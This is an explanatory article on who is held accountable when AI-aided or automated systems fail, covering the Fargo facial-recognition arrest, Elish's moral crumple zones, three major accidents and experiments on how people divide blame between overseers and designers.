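# Who is blamed when an AI system fails: the accountability of human overseers

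## What does it mean to hold a human overseer accountable?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person check what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop the system when it errs. This person is called the overseer or, in aircraft, industrial plants and vehicles, usually the operator. Radiologists, insurance reviewers, police detectives and safety drivers all work as overseers, often as one part of a larger job. When a system fails and somebody is harmed, people ask the overseer to explain, and sometimes to pay compensation. Lawyers, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how to divide responsibility among the overseer, the designers who wrote the software, and the employer who chose how much time and training the overseer got.

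### A wrong match in Fargo

In April and May 2025, a woman with fake identity documents withdrew money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, ran the photograph from a fake ID through facial recognition software, which returned a picture of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. West Fargo police passed the lead to detectives in Fargo. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also run surveillance photographs from the investigation through the software. This mistake matters because the face on a fake ID may not belong to the person carrying it.

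Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent nearly six months in custody and was released only after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Part of her detention in Tennessee was also for probation violations unrelated to Fargo, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Lipps sued the city and one of its detectives in September 2026, as Ratanpal reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026). No court has yet ruled on her claims.

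The designer is Clearview AI, the company that built the system. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the overseer's workload, training and authority. Two police forces shared that role here. West Fargo licensed the software and ran the search, while Fargo employed and trained the detectives who acted on the result. The managers include Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, who said, according to KEYT, that his executives had not known about West Fargo's purchase of the software and would not have allowed its use.

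That leaves the detective as overseer, although nobody appointed him to supervise Clearview's software and Lipps does not accuse him of running the search. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her complaint cites West Fargo and state policies that forbid officers to rely on a facial recognition match alone. Under such policies, an officer who wants to act on a match has to check it first.

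### Responsibility, accountability, blame and liability

In everyday speech, people use these four words as near synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often conflate responsibility with liability in particular.

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when they are tied to it closely enough that praise or criticism for it would be fair. Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and deserves criticism for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame has two elements, causing the harm and doing so through a faulty action. A person is liable for a harm when the law requires them to pay or be punished for it.

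Cooper and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in describing accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, and the forum asks questions, passes judgement and may impose sanctions. A forum can be a government department, an oversight committee or, in some settings, a journalist. On this account, a claim that an overseer is accountable is incomplete unless it specifies for what, to whom and in which circumstances.

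In Fargo, the four did not all apply to the same people. Zibolski did most of the public explaining. He faced reporters, admitted errors, and banned the use of other departments' facial recognition, yet Lipps did not name him as a defendant. Cooper and colleagues point out that an actor may be accountable without being directly responsible for the harm, because of a position in the hierarchy, an ability to explain, or the money to pay compensation. Fargo's mayor said that the city had contacted its insurance carrier. If the city loses and its policy covers the claim, the insurer will pay, although it had no part in the arrest.

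West Fargo's police contributed to the outcome, because Lipps's name would not have come up without their search. Whether they also deserve blame is less clear. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports Lipps's claim that a West Fargo investigator considered the same lead and declined to seek a warrant. The Fargo detective faces a claim for punitive damages against him personally. If the court rejects it, he will owe nothing, but many people who read about the case may still blame him.

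### Three arrangements of person and machine

How much an overseer can fairly be held accountable for depends partly on their place in the decision process. An overseer is "in the loop" when the system can act only after a person approves. An insurance doctor who reads a program's recommendation about a knee operation before signing an approval or denial is in the loop. The Fargo detective was too, because the software could not arrest anyone itself.

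In an on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, like a driver whose car is steering itself down a motorway. If the overseer does nothing, the action goes ahead, whereas in an in-the-loop arrangement it would be blocked.

A fully automated system has nobody in either position. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a company whose software scans an applicant's CV and recorded interview and rejects her without any person reviewing the process. The paper uses a broader definition of "in the loop" than the one above, covering anyone who can intervene in an individual decision. It deliberately does not require that person to be competent, because laws so often put people in these positions without checking that they can do the job.

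One organisation can use several oversight arrangements at once. American health insurers often require advance approval for a treatment, and say that AI never denies a request. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, who works for a hospital billing company, calls this technically true. Software approves the straightforward requests without a physician and sends the rest to a clinician. The clinician is therefore involved in every denial but has no say in which patients are at risk of one.

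### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a person supervising a delivery drone that crashes. The overseer meets the causal condition, control, if they caused the crash or contributed to it. They meet the epistemic condition, knowledge, if they understood why the drone was crashing and how to prevent it. If either condition is unmet, the overseer may still have to explain the crash or pay for the damage, but it is hard to see what they did wrong.

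Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and formal control can amount to very little. Crootof and colleagues cite the US road safety regulator's finding that, in sixteen crashes, Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. The driver was formally in control when the car hit, but had too little time to do much.

Overseers can also lack the knowledge they need to judge a decision. ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, through a system that let them reject claims without opening the patient's file. The Cigna Group says the tool only matches codes and involves no AI. Whether or not the tool counts as AI, a doctor who signs without opening the file has the power to refuse the denial but no information that would prompt a refusal. Doctors also don't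 always set their own pace. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes per request for another kind of review, according to reporting that PNHP republished, and medical directors complained that they could not do the work properly in that time.

If the complaint is right that the Fargo detective sought the warrant, he had a good deal of control. It is harder to judge what he knew. In Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*, Zibolski denies any malice and suggests "maybe it's a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight". But ignorance excuses only someone who could not reasonably have found out. Lipps alleges that her face, build and tattoos differed visibly from those of the woman on the bank footage, and that her financial records would have shown where she was. If she proves that, the detective could have corrected his false belief before he asked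 for a warrant.

Fargo's executives were in nearly the reverse position. They had the authority to ban outside searches, which they later used, but by their own account they had not known that such searches were happening. Facial recognition vendors warn customers that a match needs corroboration, so they know in general that their products sometimes return the wrong face, but they do not decide whether a particular officer asks for a warrant.

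### The problem of many hands

So control sat mostly with some people and knowledge with others. Three decades earlier, in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had called this difficulty the problem of many hands. She wrote that when many people contribute to a mishap, its most visible and immediate cause is often somewhere other than where the decisions were made.

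Cooper and colleagues describe the four levels at which she saw this happening in software. First, a company writes the program, and no single person there answers for every development decision. Second, separate groups of engineers within the company build separate parts, often on top of code from outside. Third, the program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, the program runs on hardware, so after an accident investigators may struggle to tell whether the fault was in the code, the machine or the connection between them.

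Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, increases the number of people involved. Cooper and colleagues include those who define the task, choose the data, select a type of model, train it, compare versions and monitor it in use. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model trained by another company. If the result is biased, the fault may lie with the company that said too little about proper uses, or with the one that used the model for something it did not suit. Statistical error also makes blame harder to assign. Suppose a skin cancer detector performs at its expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can call any missed tumour one of the errors they predicted, and the patient has no obvious person to complain to.

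Someone may still be at fault. Cooper and colleagues see tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet, and in Fargo much of the tracing was eventually done. The department first said that it had used the right safeguards. Zibolski withdrew that claim a week later, at a news conference on 24 March 2026, having learned only the previous Thursday that nobody had run the surveillance photographs. Lipps had been home for about three months by then. Although the people involved worked for two neighbouring police forces, their managers did not establish who had searched for what until after her release.

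One worry is that nobody will be responsible, because each contributor had too little control or knowledge to deserve blame. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The opposite worry is that the overseer will be held responsible just because they are the easiest contributor to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who absorbs blame in this way a moral crumple zone.

On the second worry, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility in ways that avoid needless "scapegoating". The Fargo lawsuit supports that worry only in part. It singles out the detective, but it also names the city, and it alleges that he failed to make checks he could have made.

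### Why organisations appoint overseers

Organisations keep putting people in oversight roles despite these risks. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons for having a human in the loop, and some, such as slowing a process down or preserving jobs, have little to do with accuracy.

The most basic reason to have a human overseer is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent them automated questionnaires and, if they did not reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its determinations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewer took part. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. Human review came with a much lower error rate, but the comparison is rough because the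 reviewers may have seen different kinds of case, and a process that is wrong 44 per cent of the time is a poor safeguard.

Rules are another reason humans are involved. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty American government policies that require humans to take part in algorithmic decisions or oversee them. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Sometimes the law encourages human involvement without requiring it. For example, makers of software that supports physicians' decisions can avoid an expensive approval process if they design the product to keep a person in the loop.

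An organisation may also want someone to answer for the system's decisions. Crootof and colleagues list the wish "to allocate liability or censure" as one of their nine reasons, and note that it tends to overlap with error correction, because the person who checks the output is the last one able to change it. But a person can be easy to censure and still be badly placed to correct errors. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, describes reviewers at large health plans who concentrate on the most complex cases, look over the lower-risk recommendations for irregularities and approve the batch, while the system records a name and a time. Knight was writing for a vendor with an interest in the subject, so the description calls for some caution. If it is accurate, the insurer can show a regulator that a human reviewed the claim and can tell a patient who approved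 the denial, even if that reviewer never had the evidence to judge it.

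## Where does the claim that operators take the blame for designers come from?

The phrase "moral crumple zone" comes from a comparison with cars, whose front ends fold up in a crash so that the people inside are less badly hurt. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation in a similar way, by taking the blame when it fails.

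Elish takes up Nissenbaum's problem of many hands and asks who ends up being held responsible. Engineers, managers and regulators share control of an automated plant or aircraft, but they act through the machine, often years before an accident, so outsiders seldom see their part in it. Journalists and officials looking for an explanation find the operator's last actions first and hold the operator responsible.

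Formal rules can have the same effect. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, even though software controls it for most of a typical flight. According to Elish, certifiers treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a crash then results from the way pilot and autopilot interact, the autopilot has not failed by that standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

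Elish says that her subject is public perception of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability, and that she offers no new insight into what caused the accidents she discusses. A reader can therefore accept that an operator made an accident worse and still agree with her that the press exaggerated the operator's share.

But whom people blame for an accident is hard to separate from what caused it, because Elish's concept applies only where people misattribute responsibility. To tell whether they did, we first have to work out how much control the operator had. Three accidents matter most to her case, and for each we need to check what the operators could see, what designers and managers had already done, and whom other people blamed.

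### Three Mile Island, 1979

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Its second reactor had been in commercial use for three months when, at four in the morning on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and backup pumps started, but their water was blocked because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days before. A relief valve that had opened to let out pressure then jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it.

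The operators in the control room saw very little of this. The relief valve's light on the panel showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to open, so it went out even though the valve had not shut. The operators also had no direct reading of how much cooling water remained and had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. With many alarms sounding, they concluded that the system held too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. In Elish's account, the reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours and over a third of the core melted, although nobody attributed any deaths directly to the accident.

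Managers had also contributed. They had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix the clogged pipe, though it had caused trouble for weeks, and they had told workers to test valves and record the tests in a way that saved time and money.

Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish traces such coverage to press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two of the three had reason to prefer an explanation that focused on the control room operators. An Associated Press story two months later opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often so badly designed that operators struggled to follow what was happening in an emergency.

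It is less clear whom the official inquiry blamed. President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, chaired by John Kemeny, which reported in October (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). Elish quotes an early passage in which the commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. She reads this as contrasting faulty people with sound technology.

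The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called "inappropriate operator action" the major factor that had made the accident serious. It then listed reasons for the operators' actions, including poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure of organisations to learn from earlier incidents. It attributed these shortcomings to the plant's owner, its suppliers and the regulator, and judged that an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable". Physics Today reported both that the main problems were "people-related" and that the operators were not entirely to blame.

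So the "human" in "human failures" covered executives and regulators as well as the people at the controls. Elish observes that "human error" usually makes people think of operators, not designers. If she is right, newspaper readers in 1979 could have read the headline more narrowly than the investigators intended. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by Congress's audit office of eight investigations, found that most of them also blamed a combination of equipment faults, training, design and procedures, and that the regulator had known of many of these deficiencies for some time. Press coverage therefore provides much better evidence of a moral crumple zone at Three Mile Island than the inquiries do.

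### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves.

Airbus designs its aircraft so that the pilot's stick sends commands to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. In ordinary flight, under what Airbus calls Normal Law, the computer overrides any command that would make the aircraft stall, which happens when the wings meet the air too steeply to hold it up. When sensors fail, the aircraft switches to Alternate Law, which lacks this protection. The two junior pilots in the cockpit had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that normally had the protection.

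One of the pilots pulled the stick back, the nose rose, and a recorded voice announced a stall. The remedy is to point the nose down. He kept pulling back, while his colleague at one point pushed forward. Neither knew what the other was doing, because the sticks gave no physical feedback about each other's movements. Then the warning became misleading. According to Elish, the angle of the wings grew so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. The aircraft hit the ocean less than five minutes after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

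The pilots had enough information to recognise a stall, at least early on, and Elish accepts that they had time to recover. But they had less help than they should have had. According to WTOP, an Associated Press investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of tube since at least 2002. The company had begun to replace the tubes on its A330s but had not yet replaced those on this plane. Air France had not trained its crews for this failure at high altitude.

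French accident investigators recovered the flight recorders in 2011 and published their final report in July 2012. They concluded that the frozen tubes had set off the events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash, with training and the design of the warnings among the contributing factors. American news outlets led with the pilots. Elish cites a CNN report that described their "total loss of cognitive control" and didn't mention the known fault in the tubes until its second half. She compares this with a 1986 newspaper article about the A320, Airbus's first airliner of this design, in which an expert promised that it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Readers who believe an aircraft can do that will probably suspect the pilots first when it crashes.

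The pilots had died, so the defendants in the criminal case were Airbus, as designer, and Air France, as deployer. A Paris court did not rule until 2023, when it acquitted both companies of manslaughter. It found that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash. Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they then appealed the acquittals.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus and fined each €225,000, the maximum. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the judges held them "solely and entirely responsible". The judges found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines' crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train and inform its own crews. They did not rule out errors by the pilots. The presiding judge,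 Sylvie Madec, said the crew had gone as far as their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them".

The conviction may be overturned, because both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. According to Geo News' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*, lawyers expected further appeals to last years, and one thought a second full retrial was possible.

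### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* first went online as a preprint in 2016, nearly two years before its best-known example, the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The crash carries extra weight as evidence because she could not have built the original idea around it. In the later version, she asked whether self-driving cars would create moral crumple zones and answered "Probably". She also pointed to Tesla, whose drivers have since fought over the same question in court.

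Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. The car that hit her was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber had both designed the software and deployed it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents for the US government. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the software's records with video of the operator.

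| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 seconds | Label changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Label changes to "other"; the software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
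| 1.2 seconds | Label changes to "bicycle", now in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins | Looking down |
| About 1 second | Hold continues, with no alarm | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Hold ends; an alarm sounds and the software starts a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Two design decisions explain why the software tracked Herzberg for over five seconds without braking. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was trying to cross, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

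Uber's engineers had also limited the car's braking because they worried that false alarms would make it brake violently. If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 0.71 g (about seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity), the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Nothing alerted the operator when this wait began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limit after the wait, the software slowed it gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

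The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but in a British research centre's track test the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

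Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then moved the note-taking to a tablet and kept one operator, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

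The operator's conduct was poor. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone about a third of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

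The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg crossed the road while impaired by drugs. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, so "probable cause" is not a finding of guilt, but a newspaper reader could easily take it for one.

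The first headlines about the crash had the car as the subject, as in "Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Pedestrian in Arizona". Then two clips from the car's cameras came out, and broadcasters played them repeatedly. One showed the operator glancing down and then gasping. The other made the road look much darker than NTSB investigators found it to be, so the crash looked harder to avoid. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might seek charges against the operator. Elish cites this remark as a sign that blame had shifted to the operator within days.

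Not all of the blame stayed on the operator. When the investigators released their findings in November 2019, KPBS (2019) opened its story with the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian and the limits on its braking. Fortune (2019) reported the video on the operator's phone, but also Uber's removal of the second operator and its lack of a safety division.

The criminal outcome was more lopsided. In March 2019 the prosecutor for Yavapai County, who had taken over the decision about Uber, announced that she saw no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

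### How well the accidents support the argument

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea she calls a "provocation". Three fitting cases can show that the pattern exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. To estimate that, a researcher would have to collect accidents without knowing in advance whom people had blamed, or run experiments that vary who did what and keep the other facts constant. Elish says that "pilot error" has long been a catch-all explanation in aviation, but she gives no count.

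Elish also includes a case that does not fit her claim, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. If a technician quickly entered a particular wrong series of commands, the machine delivered a dose and then displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician gave another. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline included the words "Computer Mistake". Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong, the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended, and investigators had already identified the manufacturer's fault by the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.

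These conditions make her argument more precise. It now predicts that people will blame operators most when something visibly goes wrong in front of them and the machine does roughly what its designers specified. The Tempe crash fits this well, because Uber's software held back the brakes as the company's engineers had intended.

Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone becomes less useful when she extends it to Google's self-driving cars. Other motorists kept running into the back of the cars, and Google said those motorists were at fault. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven so cautiously that the people behind misjudged them, which would make the motorists a moral crumple zone, but no analysis of the collisions supports this. Unless someone first has to show that the machine's behaviour gave the person little chance of avoiding the mistake, almost anyone who makes a mistake near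 a machine could count as a moral crumple zone.

The same test weakens Elish's argument about the Tempe crash, because the operator had a clear view, working brakes and a rule against using her phone. When Elish published, it still seemed possible that the operator had been looking at Uber's tablet, which would have been part of her job. The tablet's data later ruled that out, so the blame she received was not simply misplaced. A narrower version of Elish's argument still holds, which is that the operator's fault drew attention and punishment away from Uber's. The NTSB's findings support this version, because they show that Uber had removed the second operator, left the Volvo's emergency brakes off and seldom looked at its own camera footage. Uber corrected all three after the crash, so it could have corrected them before.

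The weakest part of the argument may be the idea that blaming operators protects the technology, since there is little sign of such protection in these cases. Elish herself writes that Three Mile Island profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry. The loss of Flight 447 led to new rules for airspeed sensors as well as for pilot training, according to WTOP. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor had the company's testing privileges suspended a week later, and Uber closed its operation in the city within about two months. Perhaps the technology would have suffered more if nobody had blamed the operators, but we can't tell that from these three accidents.

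### What the 17-year delay shows

The 2026 ruling on Flight 447 appears to contradict Elish, who worried that public perceptions of fault would influence formal decisions. The appeal court knew all about the pilots' mistakes and still placed all criminal responsibility on the designer and the deployer. However, the conviction came almost 17 years after the crash, and for most of that time the best-known official account was an investigation that many people read as blaming the crew.

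The length of the Flight 447 case is not by itself evidence of a bias against pilots, because some of the delay had nothing to do with blame. Searchers needed two years to find the recorders, at a depth of around 4,000 metres, and the appeal judgment ran to more than 400 pages. French prosecutions of companies over air crashes can also be slow. On 28 September 2026 a Paris court convicted the airline Swiftair of involuntary homicide, over 12 years after a crash in the Sahel killed 116 people in July 2014, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports.

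The delay shows how much harder it is to establish a company's fault than an operator's. A cockpit recording captures a pilot pulling back on the stick, but to show that Airbus should have warned airlines sooner, lawyers had to establish what its staff knew about the tubes, when they knew it, and whether a warning or better training would have changed what the pilots did. The 2023 court accepted that the companies had made mistakes but acquitted them because that last point had not been proved. The victims' relatives kept the case going and eventually secured fines equal to a few minutes of either company's revenue.

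The blame did not shift just because time passed, though. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form in the immediate aftermath of an accident, but the headlines she quotes about the Air France pilots date from 2012, three years into the investigation. The appeal court reached a different view because it considered what had led to the pilots' mistakes. Madec said that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". She treated the pilots' mistakes as a result of the companies' failures, so the mistakes did not excuse the companies.

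The timing in Tempe helped Uber. The prosecutor cleared the company in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety culture, which gave a fuller account of the company's failings. The operator's case remained open for another four years.

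## Do people blame the overseer more than the designer?

Experiments offer a more controlled test than Elish's three accidents. Researchers usually give volunteers a short written account of a failure and ask them to rate who was at fault.

The results depend heavily on whom the volunteers are allowed to blame. Someone who can only choose between a driver and a car cannot blame the manufacturer, and may pick the driver just because it seems odd to call a car guilty. Testing Elish's claim requires letting volunteers blame the designer too, which few experiments do.

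### Car crashes after a handoff

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested how people assign fault for a crash that follows a handoff, the moment when an automated system passes control to a person. He asked 30 Americans eligible for jury service to read sixteen stories about accidents involving partly self-driving cars. In every story, the AI told the driver to take over before the crash. The stories varied in how long the AI had been driving, how often it handed over control, how soon the crash followed the handoff, and whether the AI gave up control because of light congestion or a heavy rainstorm.

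After each story, the volunteers answered the question "Who is at fault?" on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), with 50 for equal fault. The average answer was 12.53. Avery then gave the same stories to two new groups of 30 and changed the label at the top of the scale. The average was 12.45 when the label was the AI's developers and 15.36 when it was the company that created the AI. People therefore leaned strongly towards blaming the driver even when they could choose the designer. The averages are positions on the scale, so 12.45 does not mean that the developers received about 12 per cent of the fault.

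Timing has a large effect that the averages don't show. The table splits Avery's results for individual accidents into crashes soon after the handoff and crashes at least ten minutes later, and gives the average for each group.

| Alternative to the driver | All 16 accidents | 8 accidents soon after the handoff | 8 accidents at least 10 minutes later | Rainstorm, crash moments after a long AI drive |
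|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 12.5 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 27.0 |
| Its developers | 12.5 | 20.3 | 4.6 | 36.4 |
| The company | 15.4 | 21.6 | 9.1 | 33.2 |

In half of the stories, the driver had been in control for ten minutes or more. In one, the driver had been at the wheel for an hour and hit another vehicle while changing lanes. Most people would blame the driver for that crash, probably rightly, so these stories lower the average but provide little evidence about bias.

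The last column is a better test. In that accident, the AI had driven for hours, heavy rain blocked its cameras, and the car crashed moments after the driver took over. The volunteers still leaned towards blaming the driver. But when they compared the driver with the developers, the result no longer differed reliably from equal fault after Avery corrected for the number of accidents he tested.

Avery calls the tendency to blame the person who receives control "fumble bias". Calling it a bias assumes we know who deserves the blame, and the stories are too short to establish that. None of them mentions a design mistake or states that the driver could not have avoided the crash. The AI detects its limits and hands over control as its makers intended, and this is where Elish predicts that the operator will be blamed. Avery's results fit her argument, but they don't show whether people would still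 choose to blame the driver if the designer had plainly done something wrong.

Avery also checked whether the word "fault" had affected the answers. He gave 35 people one accident each and asked who was at fault, who caused the crash, who deserved blame and who should be legally liable, among other questions. This time the AI, its developers and its parent company shared one end of the scale. The averages ran from 22.77 for legal liability to 29.11 for factual cause, meaning the action without which the crash would not have happened. He found no reliable difference between the terms, though with only about two readers per accident he could easily have missed a modest one. There is little sign here that ordinary people separate blame from liability as carefully as lawyers do.

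### A judge who follows a bad recommendation

Perhaps people blame whoever acts last. Avery tested this with a story about bail, the money a defendant pays to stay out of jail before trial. In the story, a 26-year-old Black man was charged with assault and battery. An adviser recommended bail of $40,000, although $5,000 would arguably have been more usual, and the judge accepted the recommendation. The man could not pay and spent significant time in jail before the case was dismissed. Researchers who later audited the court concluded that racial bias may have affected the decision.

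The adviser was an AI for half of the 130 volunteers and a human expert with an equally good record for the other half. The volunteers rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser). With the AI, the average was 37.58, so they blamed the judge more. With the human expert, it was 46.78, which does not differ reliably from equal fault. If the volunteers had only been blaming the last person to act, the two groups should have answered alike.

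This tendency was much weaker than in the car accidents. Participants could not choose to blame the AI's developers, so the study compares blame for an overseer with blame for a machine, not a designer.

Avery then tried to reduce the effect. He recruited 80 more people and gave half of them an extra passage about handoffs. It explained that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and find it hard to override them, and that this judge had no way to tell whether the AI was right. The average was 38.28 without the passage and 49.43 with it, which is almost exactly equal fault.

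Avery describes this as a possible partial correction, and it does seem only partial. Readers of the passage learned that a judge was highly unlikely to catch the mistake, yet on average they still held the judge as much at fault as the AI. Their answers also varied more than the other group's. Avery suggests that some readers may have blamed the judge more after learning how badly people perform in this role.

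### Drivers and automated cars

Other studies of cars seem to conflict. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied cars driven jointly by a person and a machine. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), people in that study reduced the machine's share of the blame when both drivers made mistakes. In 2021, Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested.

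The two studies asked different questions. A disagreement between rival research groups does not explain the difference, because Awad worked on both. In the driving-team study, people judged how much a person and a machine were each to blame for a failure they had both contributed to. Franklin and his colleagues studied how people judge automated drivers, compared with human ones, in difficult situations. Someone can consistently think that a self-driving car should meet a higher standard than a human driver, and that a person who was sharing control and made a mistake deserves most of the blame. The driving-team study is closer to the position of an overseer.

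### An AI teammate instead of a human one

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. In each, participants read a story about a bank employee and a teammate who processed loan applications. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not say which of them had caused it. Some participants read that the teammate was an AI system, and others read that it was a human colleague. They then divided responsibility between the two on a slider, where a higher score assigned more responsibility to the employee.

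| Study | People | What went wrong | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | The volunteer's own | 47.81 | 40.81 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial information | Another employee's | About 65 | 51.42 |
| 2 | 602 | Wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 64.96 | 53.83 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not afford | The volunteer's own | 58.85 | 48.49 |
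| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Another employee's | 64.10 | 55.08 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | The volunteer's own | 55.64 | 45.30 |

In every comparison, volunteers held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI. This was true even of volunteers who imagined themselves as the employee and had a reason to shift responsibility elsewhere. The seriousness of the mistake made no reliable difference.

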